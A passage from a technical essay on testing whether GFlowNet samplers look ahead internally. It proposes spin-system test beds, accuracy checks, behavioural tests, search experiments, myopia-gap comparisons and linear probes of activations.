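For one small fixed target, the weights can store every step probability. The ten-digit strings need only 1,023 of them. A full table no longer fits for longer strings, but the weights can still store where the main modes are and how much probability each one has. If an experimenter finds a representation of the all-ones string at the first step, it might therefore be a constant learned in training rather than something computed in that pass.

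A conditional sampler is a stronger test because the right first step changes with the input. Take 16 spins with a coupling between every pair and an external field on each spin. The reward is

$$R(x)=\exp\!\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{T}\Bigl[\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_i h_ix_i\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

where a positive coupling $J_{ij}$ favours equal values for spins $i$ and $j$, and a positive field $h_i$ favours +1 for spin $i$. The description of a target consists of 120 couplings and 16 fields, and these 136 numbers determine 65,536 rewards. No single one of them says what any completion is worth, so the network cannot copy the answer from its input. If the couplings are random real numbers, the experimenter can test the sampler on targets that never occurred in training.

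Without the fields, flipping every spin would leave the reward unchanged, so the first spin should be +1 exactly half the time in every target. A network could then get the first step right by ignoring its input.

Even when a sampler performs well on new targets, the default explanation is still that it learned to estimate flows, and *The GFlowNets and Amortized Marginalization Tutorial* gives a simple recipe for training such an estimate. To learn an intractable sum $S(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$, one draws a single $y$ from $p(y\mid x)$ at each training step, computes $R(x,y)$, and trains a network that receives only $x$ to predict it with a squared-error loss. The prediction that minimizes this loss is the average of $R(x,y)$ over $y$, which is $S(x)$. Flows are sums of the same kind, and *GFlowNet Foundations* presents estimating such sums from any partial object as one of the main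 uses of the framework.

The family of targets must not be too expressive, or the problem with the SAT strings returns. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) proves that restricting a sampler to an arbitrary subset of the objects is NP-complete in general. If the description could be any logical formula, and the sampler had to produce only its solutions, no network could handle long inputs. Random couplings at an adjustable temperature avoid this problem at the sizes considered here.

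Conditional training needs one change to the trajectory balance loss. Each set of couplings has its own total, so the single number $Z_\theta$ is replaced by a second network output that estimates $\log Z$ from the description.

### What happens on states the sampler never visited

*Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) provides the most careful evidence on generalization. Its environment consists of all graphs with up to seven nodes, where each node has one of two colours. There are 72,296 states, few enough to compute the exact distribution and flows in about ten seconds on a GPU. The paper defines three rewards of increasing difficulty. The first depends on the number of nodes of each colour, the second on whether nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour, and the third on groups of four fully connected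 nodes in which at least three share a colour.

To see whether the flows can be learned, they fitted networks directly to the exact flows and step probabilities instead of using the usual GFlowNet training. They held out 10 per cent of the states for testing. They chose graphs with at least six nodes and held out all their descendants too, because a network could have interpolated random single states from close relatives. The networks generalized, and in most comparisons they recovered the distribution better than a GFlowNet trained in the ordinary way with access to every state. The step probabilities were easier to fit than the flows, perhaps because only the relative sizes of the flows matter for choosing a step.

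In a second experiment, Atanackovic and Bengio tested what the networks were exploiting. They shuffled the rewards among the graphs and recomputed the flows, which destroys any pattern in the rewards but keeps the structure of the environment. They also replaced the step probabilities with random numbers, which leaves no structure. Networks fitted the original probabilities quickly. With random numbers, the training error stayed flat for a long time before it began to fall, a typical sign of memorization. With shuffled rewards, the networks learned more slowly than with the original probabilities, but the error had no flat stretch. The shape of the construction graph therefore helps make flows learnable, whatever the rewards are.

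For a study of lookahead, this result is mostly a warning, because ordinary networks predict flows at unseen states by direct regression, as the default explanation says. The experiments also used only three random seeds, and they computed the exact flows from all the states, so some information about the held-out graphs leaked into the training data, as Atanackovic and Bengio acknowledge. The most important limit is that the held-out states belonged to the same target as the training states. A network that generalizes to unseen graphs under one reward may still fail under a reward it wasn't trained on.

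Which part of the space a sampler visits in training can matter more than how much of it. In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) trained a sampler to choose a set of items, with a reward that depended on a separate utility for each item. The training trajectories never included item 1. When a set contains 3 of 32 items, 90.62 per cent of all sets lack item 1, but even with that much coverage the sampler failed to learn the distribution. An otherwise standard run that included some uniformly random steps succeeded. Trajectories without item 1 contain no information about its utility, so no mechanism, including lookahead, could have inferred it from them.

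Exploration can also make the sampler worse. Atanackovic and Bengio found that training on trajectories not drawn from the sampler's own policy could badly damage the learned distribution on the two harder graph rewards, though not on their grids and sequences. A modest share of random steps is a reasonable compromise, provided the experimenter checks the result.

Training also gets harder as trajectories get longer. In *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, Yu (2025) derives an upper bound on the number of training trajectories needed. Up to a logarithmic factor, the bound is proportional to the number of states times the trajectory length. Going from 8 to 16 spins multiplies that product by about 500. The bound assumes, among other things, that training visits every state often enough, and networks that generalize should need far fewer trajectories. Still, it is another reason to start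 with small systems and lengthen them only after the sampler has passed its checks.

### Choosing among test beds

The measurements described so far all compare a network with the correct flows, so we first need a test bed whose correct flows we can compute. GFlowNet researchers commonly use grid worlds, sequences, small graphs and molecules. For instance, *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* (Niu, Wu and Qian, 2026) reports tests of its method on grids, biological and molecular sequences, and the structure of Bayesian networks.

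| Test bed | Exact flows | Routes to each object | New targets | A fixed place for each future decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | yes, if small | many | by moving the modes | no |
| Bit strings | yes, to about 20 bits | one, in a fixed order | depends on the reward | yes |
| Spins with couplings as input | yes, to about 20 spins | one, in a fixed order | by drawing new couplings | yes |
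| Coloured graphs, up to seven nodes | yes | many | by changing the reward rule | no |
| Molecules | not at realistic sizes | many | by changing the property | no |

Grid worlds are easy to draw and debug, and a missing mode is immediately visible as an empty corner. But each move only increases one coordinate by one, so the first move rules out very little, and the correct early probabilities depend only weakly on where the modes are. The sampler can also reach the same cell by making its moves in almost any order, so there is no particular future step that an activation could represent.

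Molecules are the most important targets in practice but the worst place to start. Nobody can enumerate them at realistic sizes. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) addresses a further problem, which is that different actions can produce the same molecule. For example, attaching a methyl group to any of the six carbon atoms in a benzene ring gives toluene, so the probability of that step is the sum of the probabilities of six actions. A sampler that gives each action its own probability without accounting for this will have the wrong step probabilities for a reason unrelated to lookahead.

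Test beds with several routes to each object also need a fixed backward policy. Otherwise, the training data can leave the flows underdetermined, as Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*. Atanackovic and Bengio used a uniform backward policy for their graphs.

Spins with couplings as input come out best, mainly because the experimenter controls how far ahead the sampler would need to look. A chain shows how this works. Let ten spins stand in a row, each coupled to the next with strength 1, and put a field of strength 1 on the last spin only. Summing over the other nine spins gives the correct probability that the first is +1:

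$$P(x_1=+1)=\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\tanh^{10}(1/T)\Bigr).$$

At a temperature of 2, this probability is 0.5002, so the sampler loses almost nothing by ignoring the far end. At a temperature of 1, it is 0.53. At 0.5, it is 0.85, and reversing the field on the tenth spin lowers it to 0.15. Cooling the system therefore makes the first decision depend on the field on the last spin.

The chain itself is too simple for a serious test, because a network could learn that short formula. Couplings between every pair of spins send influence along many overlapping routes, and no comparable formula exists for random values. Low temperatures have a second attraction: a few configurations then carry most of the probability, so a network that represented a handful of completions could get close to the right flow. At high temperatures thousands of completions share the total, and a direct estimate is probably the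 cheaper solution. If lookahead develops anywhere in these samplers, cool and moderately sized systems are a good place to look. (Continuous targets bring difficulties of their own, because a diffusion sampler has no discrete future decision to represent.)

With 16 spins, computing the exact flows for one target takes 65,536 reward evaluations and about as many additions, so computing them for thousands of test targets is practical.

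### A token for every spin

The architecture determines whether an experimenter can match activations to individual spins. A fully connected network mixes all its inputs in the first layer, so no group of activations after that belongs to a particular spin. A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each token in every layer. With one token per spin, each token can carry the spin's field and current status (+1, −1 or undecided). The couplings can enter as adjustments to the attention scores, which control how much information passes from one token to another.

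Each spin then has its own activations at every layer, long before the sampler decides it. If the network works out at the first step that spin 12 will probably be −1 if spin 1 is +1, the token for spin 12 is a natural place to store that information. The network could store it elsewhere, so not finding it at that token is weaker evidence than finding it there. The chess and Sokoban networks in which researchers found lookahead also have separate activations for each square.

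The ordinary left-to-right transformer used for language lacks this feature, because positions it hasn't reached yet have no token. It also keeps activations from earlier positions, which makes it harder to tell in which pass a calculation happened. For this test, it is better to let every token attend to every other and to recompute all activations at each step, so that only the partial configuration carries over. The sampler should also run without an external planner, such as the tree search that some researchers add to GFlowNets.

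Graph neural networks, the usual choice for molecules, have a limitation that could be mistaken for a lack of foresight. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) analyses it. In a standard graph network, each node repeatedly updates its activations by combining them with its neighbours' activations. Two nodes whose surroundings look the same at every round end up with identical activations. The Weisfeiler–Leman test, a classical procedure for comparing graphs, cannot tell such nodes apart either, and it sets an upper limit on what these networks can distinguish.

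For example, in a ring of six identical nodes, every node has two neighbours, so all six receive the same activations. Suppose the next action adds an edge across the ring, and the network scores a possible edge from the activations of its two ends. An edge between nodes two places apart creates a triangle and a pentagon, while an edge between opposite nodes creates two squares. The network has to give both edges the same score, so if the two resulting graphs have different flows, it cannot sample correctly, however long it trains.

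Da Silva and colleagues prove that, with a suitable construction process, a GFlowNet built on such networks can approximate any distribution over trees. They also show that for some simple combinations of construction graph and target, no such GFlowNet can be correct. Their remedy is a "look-ahead GFlowNet", which feeds the policy a representation of each possible next state. In the ring, the network can then distinguish the two candidate graphs and score them differently. The remedy is sensible, but it makes the sampler unsuitable for this test because the programmer has supplied one step of lookahead in the input. The mixture method of da Silva, Souza and Lahlou breaks the tie between identical nodes without showing the policy any next states. It adds random numbers to the input, which also allow the sampler to approximate any distribution for graphs built edge by edge. The problem doesn't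 arise if each spin has a token with its own field and couplings.

### Checks that come before any test of mechanism

Samplers fail too often for anyone to assume success. Da Silva, Souza and Lahlou report that GFlowNets often fail on simple targets with several modes, even over fairly small spaces. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows a sampler, trained on a target made of rings, that draws too often from a region it already fits well and misrepresents other high-probability regions.

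The ten-digit strings, whose modes are all-zeros and all-ones, show how such a failure can go unnoticed. We can compare a perfect sampler with the one whose training never included the all-ones string and which treats that string as ordinary.

| | Perfect sampler | Sampler missing all-ones |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss on all strings except all-ones | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward of a sample | 19.9 | 22.4 |
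| Probability that the first digit is 0 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Probability of all-ones | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| Total variation distance from the target | 0 | 0.20 |

The defective sampler has the higher average reward. A popular accuracy score divides the average reward of the samples by the average reward under the target and caps the result at 1, so both samplers would score 1. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva and colleagues show that this score, the number of high-reward objects found in training, and the average reward of the best ones can all mislead in the same way.

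Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, detects the error. On a target with 16 spins the experimenter can calculate it exactly, since the probability of each configuration is the product of its 16 step probabilities. For larger targets, da Silva and colleagues propose a metric called flow consistency in subgraphs. The experimenter draws a small batch of finished objects, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each set sums to 1 within the batch, measures the distance between them, and averages over many batches. In their experiments the metric tracked the true distance closely with as little as a thousandth of the computation. For the defective sampler, the distance would be 0.25 in a batch that contains both all-zeros and all-ones, but zero in a batch without all-ones. The way batches are drawn therefore matters,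 because the lost mode will almost never appear if they come only from the sampler.

Modes therefore need a separate check. In a small system, the experimenter can list every configuration whose reward exceeds that of all its neighbours and compare the sampler's probability for each with the correct one, without waiting for these configurations to appear in samples. If only one route leads to an object, the sampler's probability for that object is the product of the step probabilities along the route. If there are many routes, the experimenter can use the formula in *Avoid What You Know*, which involves drawing routes back from the finished object with the backward policy, dividing each route's forward probability by its backward probability, and averaging the results.

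Testers also have to measure error at each construction step, because the overall distance doesn't show where the error arose. Early errors can do more damage than late ones. If all ten-digit binary strings had equal reward, a sampler that started with 0 in 60 per cent of cases instead of 50 would be at a distance of 0.1 from the target. The same mistake at one of the 512 states before the last digit would produce a distance of 0.0002. Da Silva and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for general targets and find that the damage depends on how much flow passes through the faulty step.

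Niu and colleagues supply a convenient measure for a single state. Their evaluation function $V(s)$ equals $\log F(s)$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the continuations that the sampler would produce from $s$ and the correct ones. They train a network to estimate it, but on a small target one can compute it exactly by working backwards from the finished objects:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}P_F(s'\mid s)\Bigl[V(s')+\log P_B(s\mid s')-\log P_F(s'\mid s)\Bigr],\qquad V(x)=\log R(x).$$

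The gap $\log F(s)-V(s)$ is 0 where all later steps are correct. For the sampler that misses the all-ones string, the gap is 0.22 at the empty string. It is 0 if the first symbol is 0, but 1.07 if the first symbol is 1, and it reaches 2.76 after nine 1s. Following the larger gap at each step therefore leads to the missing string.

A dropped mode would distort the later tests in both directions. Suppose a conditional sampler has the same defect and ignores what its input implies about the all-ones string. Tripling that string's reward should lower the probability of starting with 0 to 0.50, but this sampler would stay at 0.87. The experimenter might conclude that it ignores distant rewards, when in fact it might compare all the futures it covers and miss only the all-ones string.

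It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a collapsed sampler with looking ahead. *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* (2022) describes an autoregressive sampler trained on a simple magnet in which every spin is coupled equally to every other. Below the critical temperature, the target has two modes, one with most spins up and one with most spins down. Training mostly ended in one of two collapsed solutions, each covering a single mode. The sampler then draws every spin independently with the same fixed bias. A probe trained to predict the eventual majority from the first step's activations would be right almost every time because the majority hardly ever changes, even though the sampler needs no information about later spins.

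Missing one of two equal modes would barely change the usual loss. It lowers the entropy by $\log 2$, about 0.69, whatever the size of the system. That is 0.043 per spin for 16 spins and 0.0007 per spin for 1,000, which is too small to notice among ordinary fluctuations. The total variation distance, however, is about one half at either size.

A third kind of error arises when the network encodes information that its policy doesn't use well. When Atanackovic and Bengio trained samplers on trajectories from other sources, the learned distribution was sometimes far from the target, yet the rewards implied by the learned flows remained reasonable, even on unseen states. A probe of such a network might recover accurate reward information even though the policy used it poorly.

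All these checks should cover held-out targets and several training runs. Da Silva, Souza and Lahlou report that results can depend on the random seed, and the checksum experiment of Gritsaev and colleagues showed that few runs may converge. The experimenter should set the pass mark before examining the inside of any network, test every run that meets it, and report how many did not. If none passes, it helps to fit the same architecture directly to the exact step probabilities, as Atanackovic and Bengio did with their graphs. If that network succeeds, the architecture has enough capacity and the problem is in the sampler's training. If it fails, the experimenter needs a larger network or a warmer target.

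## Testing behaviour before opening the network

A sampler can pass its accuracy checks and still choose early steps by a short-sighted rule, if the rule works well on most of the test targets. An experimenter can expose such a rule by changing the input and reading the output probabilities, without looking at any activations. These tests should come first, because each altered target takes only one forward pass and because there is little reason to look for representations of distant futures in a network whose early steps don't respond to distant rewards.

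### Changing a reward that lies far ahead

If the earlier chain of coupled spins has 16 spins and the field acts on spin $k$ only, the correct probability that spin 1 is +1 is $\tfrac12(1+\tanh^{k}(1/T))$. Reversing the field should lower this probability by $\tanh^{k}(1/T)$, even though the sampler won't set spin $k$ until $k-1$ steps later.

| Spin with the field | Exact shift at $T=1$ | Exact shift at $T=0.5$ | Shift if the sampler ignores spins after the fourth |
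|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.93 | correct |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.86 | correct |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0 |

The test needs low-temperature targets. At a temperature of 1, even a perfect sampler hardly responds to the field on spin 16, so a small error in the network would hide the difference between the two samplers.

With random couplings, the experimenter computes the exact shift by summing over all completions before and after the change. The natural scale is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that spin 1 is +1. For each $k$, the experimenter changes the field on spin $k$ in many held-out targets and fits a line relating the network's change in log-odds to the exact change. A slope near 1 means the network responds correctly at that distance, and a slope near 0 means it does not respond to the change. If the slope drops from 1 to 0 as $k$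 increases, the drop marks the sampler's horizon.

When every pair of spins has a coupling, spins that are far apart in the order of construction still affect each other directly. Spin 12 may be eleven steps away from spin 1, but a network could get most of its effect right by multiplying their coupling by the field. To rule this out, some test targets should have no direct coupling between the two spins, so that the influence has to pass through other spins. Training should include such targets too, or the network may fail on them only because they are unfamiliar.

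A network may respond weakly to a change in a distant reward because it has trouble telling similar inputs apart, even if it doesn't neglect the future. da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026), in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, trained samplers on a line of positions, where each step either stops or moves one or two positions forward. Stopping at position 2 or 20 earned 1,000 times as much as stopping anywhere else, so a good sampler often stops at 2 but almost never at 3. An ordinary two-layer network gave nearly identical probabilities at both positions for a long time, and took about 100 times as many training iterations to separate them as a network with a memory of its path. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difficulty state aliasing. A useful control is to change a nearby reward by an amount that should shift the first-step probabilities as much as the distant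 change should. If the network misses that change as well, the reward's distance is not the problem.

### Targets on which a nearby rule fails

Another test uses targets where short-sighted rules and the correct calculation disagree. An example is a row of three spins with couplings of 1, a temperature of 0.5, a field of +0.5 on spin 1 and a field of −2 on spin 3. A rule that ignores spin 3 gives spin 1 a probability of 0.88 of being +1. The correct probability is 0.21, because the strong field on spin 3 pulls spin 2 towards −1, and spin 2 pulls spin 1 the same way.

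For 16 spins, the experimenter can build a family of such rules. The rule with horizon $d$ deletes every field and coupling that involves a spin more than $d$ places ahead and does the exact calculation on the rest. On many random targets, a rule with a moderate horizon may come close to the right answer, so a good average score wouldn't exclude the possibility that the network uses one. The experimenter should therefore test the network on targets where the rule is wrong by, say, 0.3 or more, and select them by exact calculation before running the network so that the choice can't favour either outcome.

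Rules that fail in other ways are also useful comparisons. One scores each first step by its best completion, which gave badly wrong probabilities on the three-bit targets. Another is a linear model fitted to the correct log-odds from the fields and the couplings of spin 1 alone. A network that stays accurate where all these rules fail is not using any of them. If its errors closely match those of one rule, it has probably learned something similar, so there is less reason to expect lookahead.

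### Varying the amount of computation

If a network works out distant consequences in stages, it should need more stages for longer dependencies. To test this, an experimenter can first sort states by how much they depend on the distant future, measured as the difference between the exact step probabilities and those of the short-horizon rule. The experimenter can then train samplers with two, four and eight layers on the same targets and compare their errors across the sorted states.

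If extra depth reduces the error everywhere, the deeper network is simply a better fit. A reduction concentrated on the long-range states is more interesting, but those states usually start with larger errors and so have more room to improve. One way to check for this is to compare them with short-range states on which the shallow network did equally badly. Another useful comparison is between the deep network and a wider one with as many parameters. If the wider network shows the same pattern, the improvement comes from capacity rather than additional stages.

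A recurrent network, which applies one block of layers repeatedly, avoids part of this problem because the experimenter can change the number of repetitions without changing the parameters. Some Sokoban agents solve more levels when they get extra computation before acting. Training should also vary the number of repetitions, since a network trained only with four may produce nonsense after eight. Even a clear result would only show that the computation has several stages, which a direct flow estimate can also need if it uses a complicated formula.

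### Adding an explicit tree search

If adding an ordinary tree search to a trained sampler improves its samples, this suggests that the sampler's own policy had left some information about the future unused. Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, although their aim was to build better samplers.

Their network outputs a value $Q(s,s')$ for each possible step, which estimates the logarithm of the flow along that step. The policy gives each step a probability proportional to $\exp Q$. In each round of search, the program follows a path from the current state to a leaf of the search tree and adds the possible next states, with the network's values attached. It then moves back along the path and recomputes each earlier value from the later ones with the soft Bellman equation.

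After the last round, the program samples a step using the revised values. For example, suppose the network's values imply a flow of 8 through a first digit of 0 and 12 through a first digit of 1, so it writes a 1 in 60 per cent of samples. If the network's values for the two steps after a 1 imply flows of 2 and 22, the search replaces 12 with their sum, 24, and raises the probability of a 1 to 75 per cent.

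Morozov and colleagues never gave the search access to the reward, so any gain must come from the network's estimates at later states, which contained information missing from its estimates at the present state. If all the estimates are consistent with one another, the update changes nothing.

| Task | Search used | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-dimensional grid with modes near the corners | in training, in sampling, or both | up to 4, 8 or 16 | faster convergence to the target in every case, fastest with both |
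| Bit strings with 60 modes and up to about $2\times10^{22}$ states | in sampling only | several budgets | better correlation between reward and sampling probability in every configuration, but sometimes only slightly |

More rounds of search improved results in both tasks but slowed sampling. On the grid, speed fell from 35.8 batches a second without search to 14.0 with 4 rounds and 6.3 with 16. Morozov and colleagues also found that a network trained on the search results did better on the grid even when it sampled without search. This is an example of background planning and isn't evidence that the trained network searches.

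These budgets are small for a test of long-range lookahead. The grid offers at most five actions per state, and each round expands one state, so four rounds mostly compare the network's estimates with its estimates one or two steps ahead. The gains show that estimates at neighbouring states disagreed, which could happen whether the sampler's horizon is long or short. On 16 spins, an experimenter could fully expand the tree to depths 1, 2, 4 and 8 and see at which depth the errors in the first step disappear.

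A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. The policy may already have been accurate, or its later estimates may contain the same mistake as its earlier ones. For example, the ten-digit sampler that has never seen the all-ones string wrongly treats it as ordinary at every state, so its estimates agree perfectly and a search without rewards would leave its policy unchanged. The experimenter should therefore compare the policy with the exact probabilities before and after the search.

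*Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a different kind of search. The program simulates complete objects, observes their real rewards, and mixes the average reward of each action into the sampler's policy. On a grid with 16 modes, the method found 8 of them after about 10,000 state visits, compared with about 15,000 for trajectory balance. In molecule design, it brought the average reward of the best 100 candidates above 8.0 after 5,204 visits instead of 12,816. The simulations could run for up to 20 steps on the grid and 8 for molecules, but Zhu and colleagues do not state how many search iterations they ran per step.

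However, the match to the target distribution on the grid got somewhat worse. Zhu and colleagues accept this because they want good candidates early and do not need proportional samples. Their search also obtains rewards that the network may never have seen. For both reasons, their gains don't measure how much of the network's existing information its policy left unused. Search with real rewards is more useful on larger targets, as a substitute for exact flows. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) shows one way to do this, by applying soft Bellman updates to a pretrained diffusion model while it samples, without changing any parameters.

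### Preparing for later tokens

Another test for foresight, used on language models, is to remove the part of training that could reward it and measure how much worse the model becomes. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses this method to separate two explanations for why activations at one token contain information about later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the present token because it will help with a later token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that help with the present token happen to be useful later too.

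Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token partly to reduce errors at later tokens, which use the earlier activations through attention. In myopic training, later tokens can still use those activations, but their errors no longer affect how the earlier computation is trained. The difference in final loss between the two kinds of training, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

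Wu and colleagues first built a task that almost requires pre-caching. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a random bit $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$. If the bit is 0, the correct output is just $x_n$. If it is 1, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

a sum over the previous ten inputs. The easy solution is to compute each sine when its input arrives and add up the stored values later. Computing all ten at once in the last layer is much harder.

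| | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Loss with myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing of the sum. Linear probes also found the sine of the current input in the ordinary models' first layer. When $p$ is 0.01, later positions use only about 10 per cent of the sines, but the model still learned to compute them.

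In natural language the effect was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But those experiments started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how much the larger models had to unlearn.

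In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 and 3.29. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because their myopic training also blocks the signal to the weights that prepare earlier tokens for attention, which Wu and colleagues left trainable. In a larger model, Gemma 2, the features that mattered more for later tokens than for the next one contributed less to predicting future tokens than the other features did. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

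A third explanation is circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it isn't. Circuit sharing matters for samplers because it needs no connection between steps. A network might compute something about spin 12 at the first step only because the same weights must compute it when spin 12's turn comes.

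### Why most samplers cannot pre-cache

Pre-caching requires activations from one step to be available at a later one. A sampler that starts a fresh pass from the state alone has no such channel. The gradient of the trajectory balance loss makes this explicit. Let $\delta$ be the difference between logarithms that the loss squares, and let the backward policy be fixed. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TB}}=2\delta\Bigl(\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta+\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1};\theta)\Bigr).$$

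Each term in the sum comes from a separate pass. The final reward affects all of them through $\delta$, but no term carries a signal from a later step into the activations of an earlier one. Myopic training would therefore have nothing to block, so the myopia gap would be zero by construction.

Such a sampler is not necessarily short-sighted. Its present step depends on the value of distant completions, so it may need to represent them to compute that step. Even a sampler that is fully myopic in Wu and colleagues' sense could therefore search internally.

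By contrast, the language models that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned as GFlowNets generate text from left to right, and the computation at each token can use the activations at all earlier positions. The training loss compares stretches of text between every pair of positions, so gradients from errors at later tokens can change what the model computes at earlier ones. Clearing the stored activations between steps wouldn't remove this information, because a left-to-right transformer recomputes the same activations when it rereads the same text. An experimenter could instead repeat the fine-tuning with those gradients blocked and compare the results, although the pretrained model may already pre-cache.

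The path-dependent sampler of da Silva and colleagues is another exception, because it carries a learned memory from step to step. They prove that if the backward policy ignores this memory, the step probabilities of a perfectly trained sampler depend only on the current state. The memory can still help the network learn those probabilities, and pre-caching could occur in it.

### Why an accurate sampler remains ambiguous

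If a sampler responds accurately at every distance, it isn't relying on stored probabilities or a rule with a short horizon, but it could still be using a learned estimate of the flows. In the chain of spins, a network could compute $\tfrac12(1\pm\tanh^{k}(1/T))$ from the position and sign of the field and pass the distance test perfectly. With random couplings, a network that approximates the flows closely enough would pass, as would one that searches internally.

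A network's errors can hint at what it represents. Suppose a network given the rewards of the ten-digit strings represents only the two modes, with rewards 30 and 10. Its samples would start with 0 in 75 per cent of cases instead of the correct 70. If the experimenter raised the reward of every ordinary string from 0.01 to 0.1, the correct figure would fall to 57 per cent, but the network's would stay at 75. This pattern would be a reason to look for representations of the two modes, but it wouldn't prove that they exist, because a network that estimated the probability directly and had learned to ignore small rewards would make the same mistake.

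## Reading future steps from the activations

Behavioural tests can suggest that a sampler represents particular futures, but finding such a representation requires looking at its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. Probes take little compute, and researchers have used them to find plans inside a network that plays Sokoban. But probe results are easy to misread. In the one GFlowNet that researchers have probed so far, the scores were excellent, but an untrained network scored almost as well.

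### How to train a probe

Take the sampler for 16 spins, with one token per spin and the couplings and fields as input. The experimenter chooses a quantity $y$ that concerns later spins, such as the log-odds that spin 12 ends up as +1, and calculates its exact value for many targets by adding up rewards. The experimenter then runs the sampler's first step on each target, saves the activations, and fits a linear probe at every layer:

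$$\hat y=w\cdot a+b.$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations at one token. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the ones that bring $\hat y$ closest to $y$ on the training targets. The probe is then scored on targets that neither it nor the sampler has seen. A convenient score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in $y$ that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

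The probe should be simple. In the first pass, the network computes every activation from the couplings and fields, so no activation can contain information about the future that the input lacks. A large enough probe could compute the flows itself from the couplings and fields. A linear probe can only form a weighted sum, so if it succeeds, the answer was already in a linearly readable form. The controls test whether training put it in that form.

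The token where the probe succeeds also matters. If the sampler computes the first step's probabilities from the token for spin 1, information about spin 12 can affect that step only by reaching that token. A quantity that the probe can read from spin 12's token in a middle layer and from spin 1's token in a later layer would fit lookahead better than one it can read only from spin 12's token.

A probe should have far fewer weights than training examples. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) probed two language models with 7 billion parameters for their later moves in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. The probes could predict a few upcoming moves from the middle and upper layers, with lower accuracy for moves further ahead. However, the study used only 320 solved puzzles for training and 80 for testing. These models have 4,096 activations per token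 in each layer, so even a linear probe had far more weights than examples. Such a probe can fit almost any labels in its training data, and a test on 80 puzzles gives a noisy score.

### What to predict when later steps are random

A sampler's later steps depend on random draws, so the sampled values are noisy labels for a probe. If spin 12 has a 0.6 probability of ending up as +1, even a perfect probe can predict its sampled value correctly only 60 per cent of the time. An experimenter might mistake this best possible score for a sign that the activations represent the future only weakly. The probe should therefore predict the probability itself, or another quantity fixed before the draws.

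The row of three spins from the behavioural tests shows how much the choice of quantity matters. It has couplings of 1, a temperature of 0.5, and fields of +0.5 on spin 1 and −2 on spin 3.

| First two spins | Flow | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 151.1 | 0.108 |
| +1, −1 | 148.4 | 0.106 |
| −1, +1 | 0.4 | 0.0003 |
| −1, −1 | 1,096.6 | 0.785 |

Spin 2 ends up as +1 with probability 0.11 overall, but the probability is 0.50 if spin 1 is +1 and 0.0003 if spin 1 is −1. A network could represent the overall probability without having evaluated either branch. The flows two steps ahead are more informative because they describe what would follow each possible first step. Their ratios within a branch make better labels than the raw flows, since a sampler needs only the flows' relative sizes to choose a step.

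Once some spins have been set, the experimenter can also train a probe to predict which modes the sampler can still reach, meaning those that agree with every spin set so far. Modes have no natural numbering that carries over between targets, so a more practical probe predicts the value of spin 12 in the best configuration still available. Comparing this probe with one for the probability of spin 12 may indicate whether the network represents the single best completion or the total over all completions. The comparison works only on targets where the two quantities differ, which is rare at very low temperatures.

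Labels can come from the target or from the sampler's own future behaviour. To get labels from the sampler, the experimenter runs it on all 65,535 unfinished configurations of a target and multiplies the step probabilities. If the sampler has passed its accuracy checks, the two sets of labels are nearly the same. Where they differ, the experimenter can see whether the activations follow the correct future or the one the sampler will produce.

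### Targets that share a first step

A probe may score well on later spins even if the sampler does not look ahead, because the probe can use the output of the present step. If the couplings tend to make spins agree, the probability that spin 1 is +1 helps predict spin 12, and every accurate sampler has to compute that probability.

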